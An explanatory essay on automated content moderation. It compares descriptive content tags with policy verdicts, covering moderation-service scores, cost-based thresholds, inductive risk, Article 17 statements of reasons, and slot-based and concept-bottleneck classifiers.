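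Balagopalan and colleagues suggest training the whole model further on normative labels, and MIT News reports that they want to find out whether a small number of these labels would be enough. Retraining the whole model may change its tags to suit one policy, as joint training did in Koh and colleagues' models. Fitting only a new rule, which Balagopalan and colleagues didn't do, would leave the tags available for other policies.

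The price of labelling seems manageable. The researchers paid labellers about $23,800 for the four settings and three conditions, or roughly $2,000 for 40,000 judgements in one condition. Fitting four numbers would take far fewer judgements. But every policy, and every substantial change to it, would need its own sample, as with the BBFC's tool.

Somebody also has to choose whose verdicts the rule will copy. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) compared how 16,221 Americans judged comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Women were slightly more likely than men to want comments removed (predicted probabilities of 33% and 30%), although they did not see more toxicity in them. Asian respondents also perceived no more toxicity than their counterparts, yet they had the highest removal rate of any racial group, at 39%. A rule fitted to one group's decisions would therefore be wrong for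 another, even if both groups described the comments the same way.

In Chen and Lee's simulations, moderation reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 22.5% when men made up 10% of the moderation team, but by 12% when men made up 90%. An operator that uses a fitted rule should therefore publish who supplied the verdicts.

### Other meanings of "descriptive"

Researchers use "descriptive" labelling in more than one sense, so results are easy to misread. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, 2021) call labelling *descriptive* when it records people's varied beliefs, and *prescriptive* when it makes everyone apply one belief set out in guidelines. Their descriptive labels describe the labellers' opinions, whereas the descriptive labels in the experiment on meals and dogs describe the item.

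Röttger and colleagues asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two groups decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

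| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not increase agreement between people. This matters for tags as well as verdicts, because labellers given a one-line definition of "hate speech" or "high sugar" may apply their own standards. Detailed guidelines can make their answers consistent, which is the purpose of NICAM's film examples.

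Balagopalan and colleagues call both of these paradigms descriptive, in their own sense of the word, because neither asks people to judge whether a post breaks a content policy. That label is debatable for the group with detailed guidelines, because when a platform bans hate speech and defines it at length, deciding whether a post meets the definition is very close to deciding whether it breaks the rule.

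### Related evidence from people and language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly, either with people or with language models. Balagopalan and colleagues did find the same tendency to report more violations when they used a larger existing collection of comments to test models trained on descriptive labels. The other support comes from studies that asked somewhat different questions.

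In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), the survey whose data Chen and Lee reanalysed, more than 17,000 people rated online comments. They said they personally would not want to see a comment in only 37% of the cases where they rated it at least slightly toxic. Three in ten participants would never remove any comment, and a tenth of those had rated at least one comment extremely toxic. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) found similar reluctance in two preregistered studies with almost 9,000 Americans. Only violent threats against minority groups led a narrow majority to want the post removed or the account suspended.

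These results are consistent with the leniency of the normative group, but they measure something else. "Toxic" is already partly a judgement, and the participants said what they wanted done, with no written rule to apply. Someone can believe that a post breaks a platform's rule and still oppose that rule.

Among recent tests of language models, the closest in name is in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026). Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave six models 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications but different demographic backgrounds. They asked each model what was likely to happen, such as which candidate an employer would pick (the descriptive prompt), and what should happen (the normative prompt). For each model, they subtracted the share of equal-treatment answers under the descriptive prompt from the share under the normative prompt.

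The average difference ranged from +0.55 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to −0.14 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so some models answered the two kinds of question very differently and others hardly distinguished them. In a simplified version of the prompts, removing a single cue word such as "should" or "likely" changed a model's average by as much as 0.46. Answers to a prompt asking for tags might be just as sensitive to wording, but this study can't show that, because predicting an employer's choice is a different task from reporting what is in a photograph.

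Other findings suggest that language models might also judge facts differently from rule violations. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that models' answers drift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal, so values may influence even answers to requests for plain description. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Over Content* that models acting as judges became more lenient when their instructions mentioned the consequences of a verdict. The four models in the first study by Nunes and colleagues responded to both the wording and the purpose of a rule, as people did, even in stories written after the models' training data ended.

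Researchers could run a direct test at little expense by showing a model the 2,000 meals, asking about the three features in one session and the school's policy in another, and comparing both sets of answers with those of the human labellers. If applying the any-feature rule to the model's tags produced more violations than its direct verdicts did, the gap would extend to systems in which no person does the labelling.

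## Moderation services that return category scores

Many websites buy their detection layer instead of building one. A site sends a post or picture to a moderation service, which returns a list of categories with scores, and the site's own software decides what to do. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, notes that smaller services can buy classifiers they couldn't afford to develop, but may need resources to adapt them to their own policies. A vendor can't know every customer's rules, so it has a commercial reason to sell descriptions and leave the verdict to the customer. OpenAI and Hive, a company that sells moderation models, do this to different degrees.

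### One flag or many classes

OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a free service that checks text and images against 13 categories. The service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false value for each category, plus an overall value called "flagged". In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which counts as true, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which counts as false.

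The frame is flagged because OpenAI says one true category is enough. This is the any-feature rule from the experiment on meals and dogs, and errors accumulate in the same way. If each of the 13 categories had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, about 12% of harmless items would be flagged.

OpenAI suggests using the flag for a first-pass decision, but tells developers to treat the scores as "signals for your application's policy". A news archive can therefore ignore the flag on the war frame, while a children's app can act on the lower score for graphic violence. The flag's meaning has also changed. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes earlier documentation in which "flagged" meant a breach of OpenAI's own usage policies. It now means "potentially harmful". This suits customers whose rules differ from OpenAI's, but it is harder to check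 because no written rule defines it.

Hive's *Visual Moderation* describes a service that returns no overall flag. Its model classifies an image on many narrow questions, which Hive calls *heads*. The gun head, for example, has four classes: a gun in someone's hand, a gun not in a hand, an animated gun, and no gun. Customers choose which classes matter and set a threshold for each. Hive also maps its classes to an advertising-industry framework for brand safety, so one set of tags serves more than one scheme.

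The scores from Hive's *Text Moderation* are closer to harm verdicts. Six categories, including hate, violence and drugs, use a scale from 0 (benign) to 3 (most severe). Others, such as spam and phone numbers, use only 0 and 3, where 3 means the content is present, regardless of severity. A customer who blocked everything at level 3 would therefore block phone numbers as well as death threats.

When a customer sends OpenAI an image without text, the service returns 0 for seven categories, including sexual content involving minors, because the model doesn't check images for them. A separate field shows which kinds of input each score covers, but software that reads only the scores will treat the unchecked content as absent. Hive returns −1 when a head doesn't support the language of a message, which is harder to misread than 0.

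### Sorting the categories

The sample below is sorted by definition, since a category's name can mislead.

| Category | Service | Definition, shortened | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | OpenAI | Depicts death, violence or physical injury | Descriptive |
| Self-harm/intent | OpenAI | The speaker expresses an intention to self-harm, or is doing so | Descriptive |
| Harassment | OpenAI | Expresses, incites or promotes harassing language | Evaluative |
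| Hate | OpenAI | Expresses, incites or promotes hate based on race, religion and similar traits | Evaluative |
| Gun in hand | Hive | Photograph of a person holding or touching a gun | Descriptive |
| Overlay text | Hive | Text digitally added to an image | Descriptive |
| Child safety | Hive | A child of 11 or younger, bare from the waist up | Descriptive |
| Animal abuse | Hive | Animals beaten, tortured or treated inhumanely | Evaluative |
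| Controversial (hate, level 1) | Hive | Language about protected groups that might imply prejudice or provoke conflict | Evaluative |

"Child safety" has one of the plainest definitions in the table, although the name sounds like a judgement. The name can also confuse people, because a picture of a fully dressed child gets the class "no_child_safety".

Hive's image classes are mostly descriptive, while both companies' text categories include more judgements. One likely reason is that the objects in a picture are often enough to describe it, while the harm in a sentence depends more on how the speaker uses the words.

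Even the descriptive classes involve choices about what to include. Hive excludes boxing and police brutality from its "fight" class, so a customer looking for police violence would need another tag. Its "animal abuse" class, named for a thick concept (one that both describes and evaluates), covers cages that are too small but not injuries to fish, reptiles or amphibians. Hive publishes these boundaries, so a customer can at least compare them with its own policy.

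Customers' policies also shape the list of categories. Hive added an "undressed" class for platforms that allow mildly suggestive pictures but don't allow pictures of naked people with an overlay hiding the explicit parts. Kijkwijzer's categories similarly came from a theory of harm, and INHOPE's came from criminal law.

Other vendors use the language of harm verdicts for categories that describe content. Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* includes language that merely describes guns under the category Violence, and AWS's *ModerationLabel* describes every label as a type of "inappropriate, unwanted, or offensive content".

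### Why a threshold is a value choice

Suppose a service reports a probability $p$ that a post breaks a site's rule. If the site removes a post that follows the rule, the error is a false positive, with loss $C_{FP}$. If it leaves up a post that breaks the rule, the error is a false negative, with loss $C_{FN}$. Correct decisions have zero loss.

The expected cost of removing the post is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and the expected cost of leaving it up is $p\,C_{FN}$. Removal is the cheaper choice when

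$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$$

Adding $p\,C_{FP}$ to both sides and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

For a children's app where a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. For a news archive where a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. If both exclude graphic violence and treat OpenAI's score of 0.38 for the war frame as the probability that it is graphic, the app blocks the frame and the archive shows it.

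These harms include a frightened child and a suppressed news photograph, and somebody has to decide how many of one equal the other, because that can't be measured. Ofcom likewise says that services that remove posts automatically must choose which rates of false alarms and misses to accept.

Customers who keep a default threshold also accept its trade-off between false alarms and misses. Hive suggests starting at 0.9 for any class. If its scores were accurate probabilities, that threshold would suit a customer who thinks a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the reverse of the children's app's priorities. Hive tells customers to refine the threshold, but a small site without a data team may never do so.

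The formula also needs *calibrated* scores, which means that of all the posts scored 0.3, about 30% really break the rule. The older OpenAI documentation quoted on the forum warned against reading the scores as probabilities. A site can get around this by labelling a sample of its own posts and counting the errors at several thresholds. The figures here are invented:

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss is 9 times as bad | Total cost if a false alarm is 4 times as bad |
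|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 130 | 170 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 30 | 280 | 70 |

The app should set its threshold at 0.5 and the archive at 0.8, regardless of what probabilities the scores correspond to. But OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its model and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration, so a customer may have to choose its threshold again even if its values and rules stay the same.

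Many sites also have the option of sending a post to a person. If a human check costs $C_R$ and always gives the right answer, it is the cheapest option when

$$\frac{C_R}{C_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{C_R}{C_{FP}}$$

At the archive, where the costs are 4 and 1 and a check costs 0.5, staff would review anything that scores between 0.5 and 0.875. A cheaper check would widen that range.

Misses in the same category can also do very different amounts of harm. Google Cloud compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, although a reader might consider the second more severe. If the harm from a miss rises with severity, the second sentence needs a lower threshold, but a confidence score alone can't be used to set one because it doesn't measure severity. Hive's severity levels help if the customer agrees with the ranking.

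### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science have argued about the same choice since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

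This is now called the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of error in drawing a conclusion from evidence. In a passage quoted in *Gatekeeping* (2026), Heather Douglas, who revived the argument, notes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

The main reply is that scientists can report a probability and let others act on it. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The evidence may be good enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey, but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. If both receive the probability, each can weigh it against the consequences they face.

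Under Jeffrey's proposal, the detection layer returns probabilities and each policy has its own threshold. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) applies the same principle in test questions for AI. One question gives the readings from a machine and the price of insuring it, but leaves out what an uninsured failure would cost. The correct answer is to report a probability, point out the missing cost and make no decision. A moderation vendor that doesn't know its customers' costs is in the same position.

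Rudner had already rejected this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, which raises the same problem. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

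The regress seems less troubling for software, which can output 0.9 without anyone believing it. Another example from Douglas is more troubling. *Douglas on choices and values in science* recounts how, over 14 years, three groups examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and reached different results because they had different standards for calling a lesion cancerous. A stricter standard reduces the risk of false alarms but increases the risk of missing real cancers.

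Labellers who prepare training data make similar decisions when they choose between "a little bloody" and "very bloody". If they lean towards the milder class, so will the scores of a model trained on their answers, even if the vendor never sets a threshold. The vendor must also decide whether the model is accurate enough to sell. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) finds inductive risk in conclusions drawn from test scores too, because overestimating what models can predict has different social consequences from underestimating it.

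So Jeffrey's answer works for the threshold on each item, which a vendor can leave to its customers, but it doesn't remove the choices made in labeling the training data. A customer can correct for those only by checking the tags against its own examples or by reading definitions as detailed as Hive's.

### Intent, quotation and reclaimed words

A man might shout a slur at a stranger, who then tells friends what he was called. Two members of the group that the slur targets might use it affectionately with each other, and a teacher might ask a class why the word is offensive. A "slur present" tag is correct for all four messages containing the slur, but most policies would treat the first differently from the rest.

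Philosophers distinguish *using* a word from *mentioning* it. The man uses the slur, while the stranger and the teacher only mention it. The two friends use it too, but as a *reclaimed* word, one that members of a group have adopted for themselves. The stranger's message may also be *counter-speech*, which repeats abuse to oppose it.

Hive rates a message that denounces slurs level 1 for hate, or level 2 if it repeats the slur. Level 2 also includes calls to take away a protected group's civil rights. A site that blocks level 2 would remove both the stranger's account of the abuse and a demand that people like him lose their rights. Hive puts colloquial uses of one reclaimed spelling at level 1. The comment platform Disqus also puts reclaimed slurs and denunciations of bullying at the lowest level of its scale, which it calls "Insults".

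OpenAI warns that a chatbot's refusal can also trigger a flag if the chatbot discusses the harmful content it is refusing to provide.

Platforms' written policies often depend on intent. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) quotes a rule under which Instagram may allow hate speech if the user makes clear that they are sharing it to challenge it or raise awareness. Training data often lacks the information needed to apply such a rule. Of 42 datasets of online abuse, only 20 came with papers that mentioned intent in the labelling, and 15 gave labellers any context, such as the surrounding conversation. Three did both and also asked labellers to identify the target.

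### Whether more tags can help

Some of the missing information is in the message itself. A detection layer could tag whether the speaker quotes a slur, condemns it or aims it at someone, and a policy could then be

$$\text{remove if: slur} \wedge \text{aimed at a person} \wedge \neg\,\text{quoted} \wedge \neg\,\text{condemned}$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". This rule would spare the stranger and the teacher. But it now depends on four tags, and an error in any of them can change the outcome. An abuser might also learn to evade it by putting slurs in quotation marks.

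Combining existing tags can help too. Hive's violence head gives level 1 to both a neutral news report of a shooting and a threat to kick someone, so a newspaper can't use that head alone to keep the report and remove the threat. The bullying head gives level 2 to minor threats against a particular person, so a rule that uses both heads can separate the two messages.

Judging the two friends' use of the slur also requires information outside the message, namely who they are and how they know each other. A site could check the conversation or the users' profiles, but inferring someone's ethnicity or sexuality to moderate a joke is intrusive, and many users would resent it. Tags based on such context also apply only to that posting, like the context-dependent labels in INHOPE's case. Wang and colleagues add that more context can reduce disagreement between labellers, but can also increase it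 because people may interpret the same background differently.

The policy layer can also use facts that the platform already has and the classifier doesn't need, such as the age of an account. *fork of indigo with slightly nicer lexgen*, a public copy of Bluesky's moderation code, sends images to Hive and normally turns the resulting tags into labels. But if a "sexual" tag concerns the profile of an account less than two days old, the code files a report instead.

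Sometimes there is no evidence of a speaker's intention. Wang and colleagues note that contract law handles a similar problem by treating a signature as evidence that someone means to be bound. They suggest that platforms could ask users about their purpose before they post. Users can lie, but a tag can record their answer. A policy that depends on a stated purpose, or on whether a message addresses its target, is easier to apply consistently than one that depends on a state of mind. It will sometimes give the wrong answer, and so will a model that reads the policy directly, because it has no better access to what the speaker was thinking.

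### What Article 17 requires a platform to record

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services to send users a statement of reasons when they remove a post, make it less visible, or suspend an account because content is illegal or breaks their terms. In the statement, the service must give the facts and the legal or contractual ground for its decision, explain why the content falls under that ground, say whether it used automated means, and tell the user how to challenge the decision.

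The facts correspond roughly to tags, and the ground to the verdict. A user can dispute a fact such as "The photograph shows a person holding a gun." "Harassment, 0.91" is much less useful, because the score is a fact about the model and the category repeats the verdict. A platform that relies on evaluative categories must therefore go back to the post to find out what to tell the user.

Suppose the social site from the opening example removes the soldier's photograph after someone reposts it without a caption. A useful record, with invented details, might look like this:

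| What to keep | Example | Use in an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Tags and scores | Visible blood, 0.94 | The user can say that it is paint |
| Context consulted | No caption or source found | The user can supply the caption |
| Model version and threshold | March version, 0.9 | Staff can see whether an upgrade changed the result |
| Policy version and rule | Real violence without a news context | The user can argue that the rule doesn't apply |
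| How the decision was made | Automatically, with no human review | The statement must disclose it |

The platform needs to save these details when it makes the decision. Under the same Act, all but the smallest online platforms must accept complaints for at least six months. The vendor may replace the model in that time, so running the photograph through the service again might give a different score.

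Article 17 of the Act requires a platform to give the facts it relied on, but it doesn't require a system that separates tags from verdicts. A human moderator can write down the facts, and a platform can prompt a model that gives a verdict in one step to explain it. However, an explanation written after the verdict may not match what produced the verdict. If the platform stores the tags and has a written rule, staff can apply the rule to the tags again and check that it leads to the same decision.

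## Abuse classifiers built from smaller questions

A site that buys scores for weapons, slurs and threats still has to turn them into a decision. It could instead train one classifier directly on its own past decisions. Researchers have often compared these approaches on hate speech, where a rule usually has several conditions. The main studies from 2020 to 2023 used language models far weaker than current ones, so their absolute scores are out of date. The gap between the two approaches within each study is still informative.

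### A hate-speech policy as slots

Suppose a model is trained on two examples, "Immigrants are parasites", labelled abusive, and "I love artists", labelled harmless. These examples don't establish how to label "Artists are parasites", because that depends on whether the policy protects professions, and the model was never given the policy. To address this problem, Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, rewrote a hate-speech policy from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, in a form that a program can apply.

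They borrowed the form from software that handles spoken requests. In "Call John", the *intent* is to make a call, and "John" fills a *slot* for the contact. In the hate-speech version, each intent is a way of breaking the policy, and its slots are the conditions that must all hold.

| Intent | Slots that must all be filled |
|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | Target, protected characteristic, dehumanising comparison |
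| Threat | Target, protected characteristic, threatening speech |
| Derogation | Target, protected characteristic, derogatory opinion |
| Support for hate crime | Hateful entity, expression of support |

In "Artists are parasites", "Artists" fills the target slot and "are parasites" fills the comparison slot. The protected-characteristic slot stays empty because the policy doesn't list professions, so the post is insulting but allowed. "Immigrants are parasites" would break the rule because the policy does list immigration status, so "Immigrants" fills both the target slot and the protected-characteristic slot.

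Another slot, negative stance, is for authors who repeat a hateful view in order to reject it. "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" fills all three slots for derogation, but it also fills this one and is therefore allowed. If $S_i$ is the set of slots for intent $i$ and $n$ is negative stance, the verdict is

$$y = \Big(\bigvee_i \bigwedge_{s \in S_i} s\Big) \wedge \neg n$$

In words, a post breaks the policy if it fills every slot of at least one intent and its author doesn't reject the view.

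The policy's list of protected characteristics decides what can fill the protected-characteristic slot, so the slot is not a neutral tag. A platform that wanted to add professions to the list would have to go through its posts again, because the slot would be empty for a post about artists. A tag for the kind of group (profession, nationality, religion) would avoid this, because the platform could keep the list of protected kinds in its policy layer and edit it there.

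### What the slots cost

Crowdworkers marked the slots in 3,535 posts. The posts were hard to classify because other people had written them to fool an earlier classifier, and most of the harmless ones lacked only one slot or contained counter-speech. The model first predicted which slots a post filled, then found the words that filled each one. A fixed rule determined the intent.

The slot model reached an F1 score of 74.8% in judging whether a post was hateful. RoBERTa, a standard language model trained directly on the verdicts, reached about 80%.

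Calabrese and colleagues argue that the direct model has a weakness that its score doesn't show. They trained RoBERTa five times, changing only the random starting point. Two runs had the same F1 score, 80.7%, but on test sentences that mention a group positively, one was right 63% of the time and the other 23%. The less accurate run had apparently learned to treat the mention of a group as a sign of hate.

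This is a good reason to distrust a single accuracy figure, but it doesn't show that slots solve the problem. On a test that alters posts to mislead classifiers, the slot model scored 45.8%, while the five RoBERTa runs averaged 49.2%. The slot model also sometimes filled a slot with something that wasn't in the post, giving "women" as the target of a post about couples and "apes" as the target of one about foxes. It made errors on counter-speech too, because people often reject a hateful opinion by insulting whoever holds it, and the model labeled the insult as a derogatory opinion.

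Slots may still help the people who review posts. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the relevant paragraph of the policy, and a third with the slots highlighted. The highlighted slots saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no loss of accuracy, whereas the policy paragraph made no difference. However, people supplied these slots because the 2022 model's output was wrong too often, and about 80% of the posts had correct explanations. The saving therefore depends on better tags than that model could produce.

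### Yes-or-no questions about themes

Engineers at LinkedIn broke policies into questions instead. In the system that Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues (2023) describe in *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering*, a language model answers yes or no to a question about each theme of a policy, and a logical formula combines the answers. Their spam policy covers 17 kinds of goods and services, from lottery tickets to weapons:

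$$\text{spam} = \text{promotes or sells} \wedge (q_1 \vee q_2 \vee \dots \vee q_{17})$$

The model answers the first question for every post and the other 17 only if the first answer is yes. Most posts are harmless and need only the first question, so the total computation is close to that of a single classifier. If the company starts allowing cryptocurrency and bans advertisements for prescription drugs, it removes the question about cryptocurrency and adds one about those advertisements.

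The engineers compared the system with direct classifiers built on the same four language models. They measured recall at 95% precision, which is the share of violations a system catches when 95% of the posts it flags are violations.

| Test | Direct classifier | Questions and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, with every theme in the training data | 41.4% | 48.2% |
| Spam, after a change that added new themes | 11.4% | 33.7% |
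| Hate speech | 78.8% | 85.9% |

The middle row is the best evidence here that smaller questions make a policy easier to change. The model had no training examples for the new themes, yet it caught about three times as many violations as the direct classifier. It still missed two-thirds of them, and it did much worse on some themes than on others. With one of the language models, only a third of the flags for selling human body parts were correct, and the system caught 21% of the real cases.

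Many of the questions look like content tags, such as whether a text mentions cannabis, but training changed their meaning. Mullick and colleagues paired harmless posts with these questions and set the answer to "no". For some pairs, they deliberately chose the question that an automatic check had matched most closely to the post. A harmless news item about cannabis law could therefore teach the model to answer "no" when asked whether the text mentions cannabis. A "yes" comes to mean something closer to "breaks the cannabis rule", which helps to catch spam but would mislead developers of a children's app who wanted to avoid the subject altogether.

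Separate answers can also lose the connection between two facts. The hate-speech formula flags a post if it is hateful and mentions a trait such as race or nationality. A post that praises Polish cooking and then abuses a referee could get a "yes" to both questions. The direct classifiers had more trouble with this kind of distinction, though. They wrongly flagged 71% of 116 posts that were hateful but didn't attack anyone for such a trait, compared with 40% for the questions. The slot model made a related mistake when a post mentioned several groups, attaching the hostile words to the wrong one. Calabrese and colleagues suggest nesting each opinion under its target, so that the record shows who is insulted.

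### Thresholds tuned for a new policy

A platform that already receives scores may only need better thresholds. Son, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, worked on this at Hyperconnect, the company behind the social app Azar. They call each tag a *subtask*, and one of their examples is a rule for a children's platform:

$$\text{remove if: child} \wedge (\text{weapon} \vee \text{physical violence})$$

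Each of the three tags needs its own threshold, because a score of 0.42 may be strong evidence of a weapon but weak evidence of violence. The method uses a sample of posts that people have labelled under the new policy to search for the set of thresholds that catches the most violations at a required precision.

The method first replaces each score with its rank in the sample, which makes the tags comparable. Then it adjusts all the thresholds together in small steps. With a strict cut-off, a tiny change to a threshold usually affects no posts, so there is no way to tell which direction to move it. The method therefore treats the cut-off as a smooth curve when it calculates each step. The search takes a few seconds and does not change the tagging models.

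Son and colleagues tested this approach on Korean hate speech, using nine subtasks, and compared it with a classifier trained only for that policy. The two tests were flagging harmful posts and clearing harmless ones so that nobody had to review them. The table shows the recall on each test. For the tuned thresholds, it shows the best result from three settings.

| Required precision | Flagging: direct | Flagging: tuned | Clearing: direct | Clearing: tuned |
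|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.7% | 94.4% | 27.6% | 30.8% |
| 95% | 86.9% | 85.1% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| 97.5% | 78.6% | 74.5% | 2.4% | 14.4% |

Neither approach is better overall. The researchers appear to have tuned and scored the thresholds on the same posts, which would make the method look somewhat better than it is, although nine thresholds leave limited room for overfitting. On 23,596 moderated items from Azar, the tuned thresholds had 6.5% higher recall than those experts set by hand, at 98.5% precision, but that test didn't include a direct classifier.

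A tag-based classifier that only matches a direct classifier is useful to a platform with many policies, because the platform can use the same tagging models for all of them. Each policy still needs its own labelled sample to fit the rule that turns tags into a verdict.

### Training the tags and the rule

The slot model and the question system both use hand-written rules. In a *concept bottleneck model*, the design behind the notation $f(g(x))$, training produces both the concept predictor $g$ and the rule $f$. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train them.

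In *independent* training, $f$ learns from the correct concepts that people have supplied, and never sees the mistakes of $g$. In *sequential* training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from its predictions, so $f$ can allow for a concept that $g$ often gets wrong. *Joint* training adjusts both at once to minimise

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x), c_j\big)$$

The first term penalises errors in the final label $y$ and the second penalises errors in the concepts $c_j$. If $\lambda$ is small, the model can lower its total penalty by predicting the concepts less accurately where that improves its prediction of the label.

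Correcting a concept by hand shows how far it has drifted from its intended meaning. On the knee x-rays, replacing two of the ten predicted features with the right values reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on an arthritis scale from 0 to 3. When the researchers corrected all ten, the independent model did best because its $f$ had learned from correct features. But in a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, correcting the features made the grades slightly worse, so a moderator who fixed a tag in such a system could turn a right decision into a wrong one.

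Named concepts can also make a model rely less on irrelevant clues. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species had one kind of scenery in training and another in the test. The direct model misidentified 63% of the birds and the independent model 48%. A hate-speech classifier that reacts to a group's name makes a similar mistake to a bird classifier that relies on the background. Tags would help only if the tagging model didn't react to the name in the same way.

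### Scores that carry more than their names

Even an accurate tag can contain hidden information. Suppose a model scores posts for "mentions a nationality", with a threshold of 0.5, and gives friendly posts about Poland 0.93 and hostile ones 0.97. Every tag is correct, since all the posts mention a nationality, but a rule trained on the raw scores can learn to remove anything above 0.95. The tag's name doesn't indicate that its score also measures hostility. If a moderator confirms the tag on a friendly post by setting the score to 1, the rule removes the post.

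Researchers call this *leakage*. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), it occurs when the second step receives scores instead of yes-or-no labels. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount as

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here $c$ is the set of yes-or-no concepts, $\hat{c}$ is the set of scores, and $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the verdict $y$. Leakage is the further uncertainty that the scores remove once the yes-or-no answers are known. In the Polish example, the scores fully determine which posts are hostile, even though the answer "yes" gives no information about this.

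High accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, where concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are meant to measure. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that perform about equally well but leak different amounts. One direct check for leakage is to predict the label using only concepts that should be irrelevant to it. If the prediction is still good, the scores must contain other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) builds on this check.

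Another check for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels, so that each picture has another picture's concepts, and then retrain the model. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies this check and a second one to image classifiers. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but an existing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its second step used continuous scores.

Passing only yes-or-no tags to the policy layer closes this channel, but it also discards real uncertainty about the tags, which the fitted rule for meals depended on. Some models also have a side channel that lets the second step see the input as well as the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing it can substantially reduce accuracy. A company with one policy might reasonably accept some leakage for a better verdict. Leakage is a more serious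 fault in tags that several policies share, because the hidden information reflects the policy used in training.

### How tag errors compound

If a verdict needs five tags, each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

If each of five tags is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, 23% of items will have at least one wrong tag. With 20 such tags, only 36% of items would be free of errors. To get all five tags right on 95% of items, each tag would have to be right about 99% of the time.

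However, a wrong tag doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. If the model misses the comparison in "Artists are parasites", the post is still allowed because the protected-characteristic slot is empty. Suppose the model tags each of the three dehumanisation slots correctly 95% of the time. It would miss 14% of the posts that fill all three. It would wrongly flag a post like the one about artists only if it tagged the two filled slots correctly and also marked the empty one as filled, which has a probability of $0.95^2 \times 0.05$, or 4.5%.

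As in the meal example, errors affect fewer items when they occur together. All five tags may be wrong on a misspelt or sarcastic post and right on a plainly written one.

Overlapping tags also help. In the bird experiment, the independent model got each of the 112 features wrong about 3.4% of the time. If those errors were independent, it would have described only about 2% of the photographs perfectly, yet it named the right species in 76%. Many features point to the same species, so a few mistakes rarely change the answer. Moderation rules often lack this overlap. When a verdict depends on whether the author rejects a hateful view, no other tag can make up for a mistake about the author's stance.

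In the Korean results, most of the difficulty in clearing harmless posts must have come from the posts themselves rather than from errors compounding across tags. Clearing a post as harmless required nine "no" answers, and at 95% precision the tuned thresholds cleared only 17% of harmless posts, though they caught 85% of harmful ones. The direct classifier, which didn't combine any tags, also cleared 17%.

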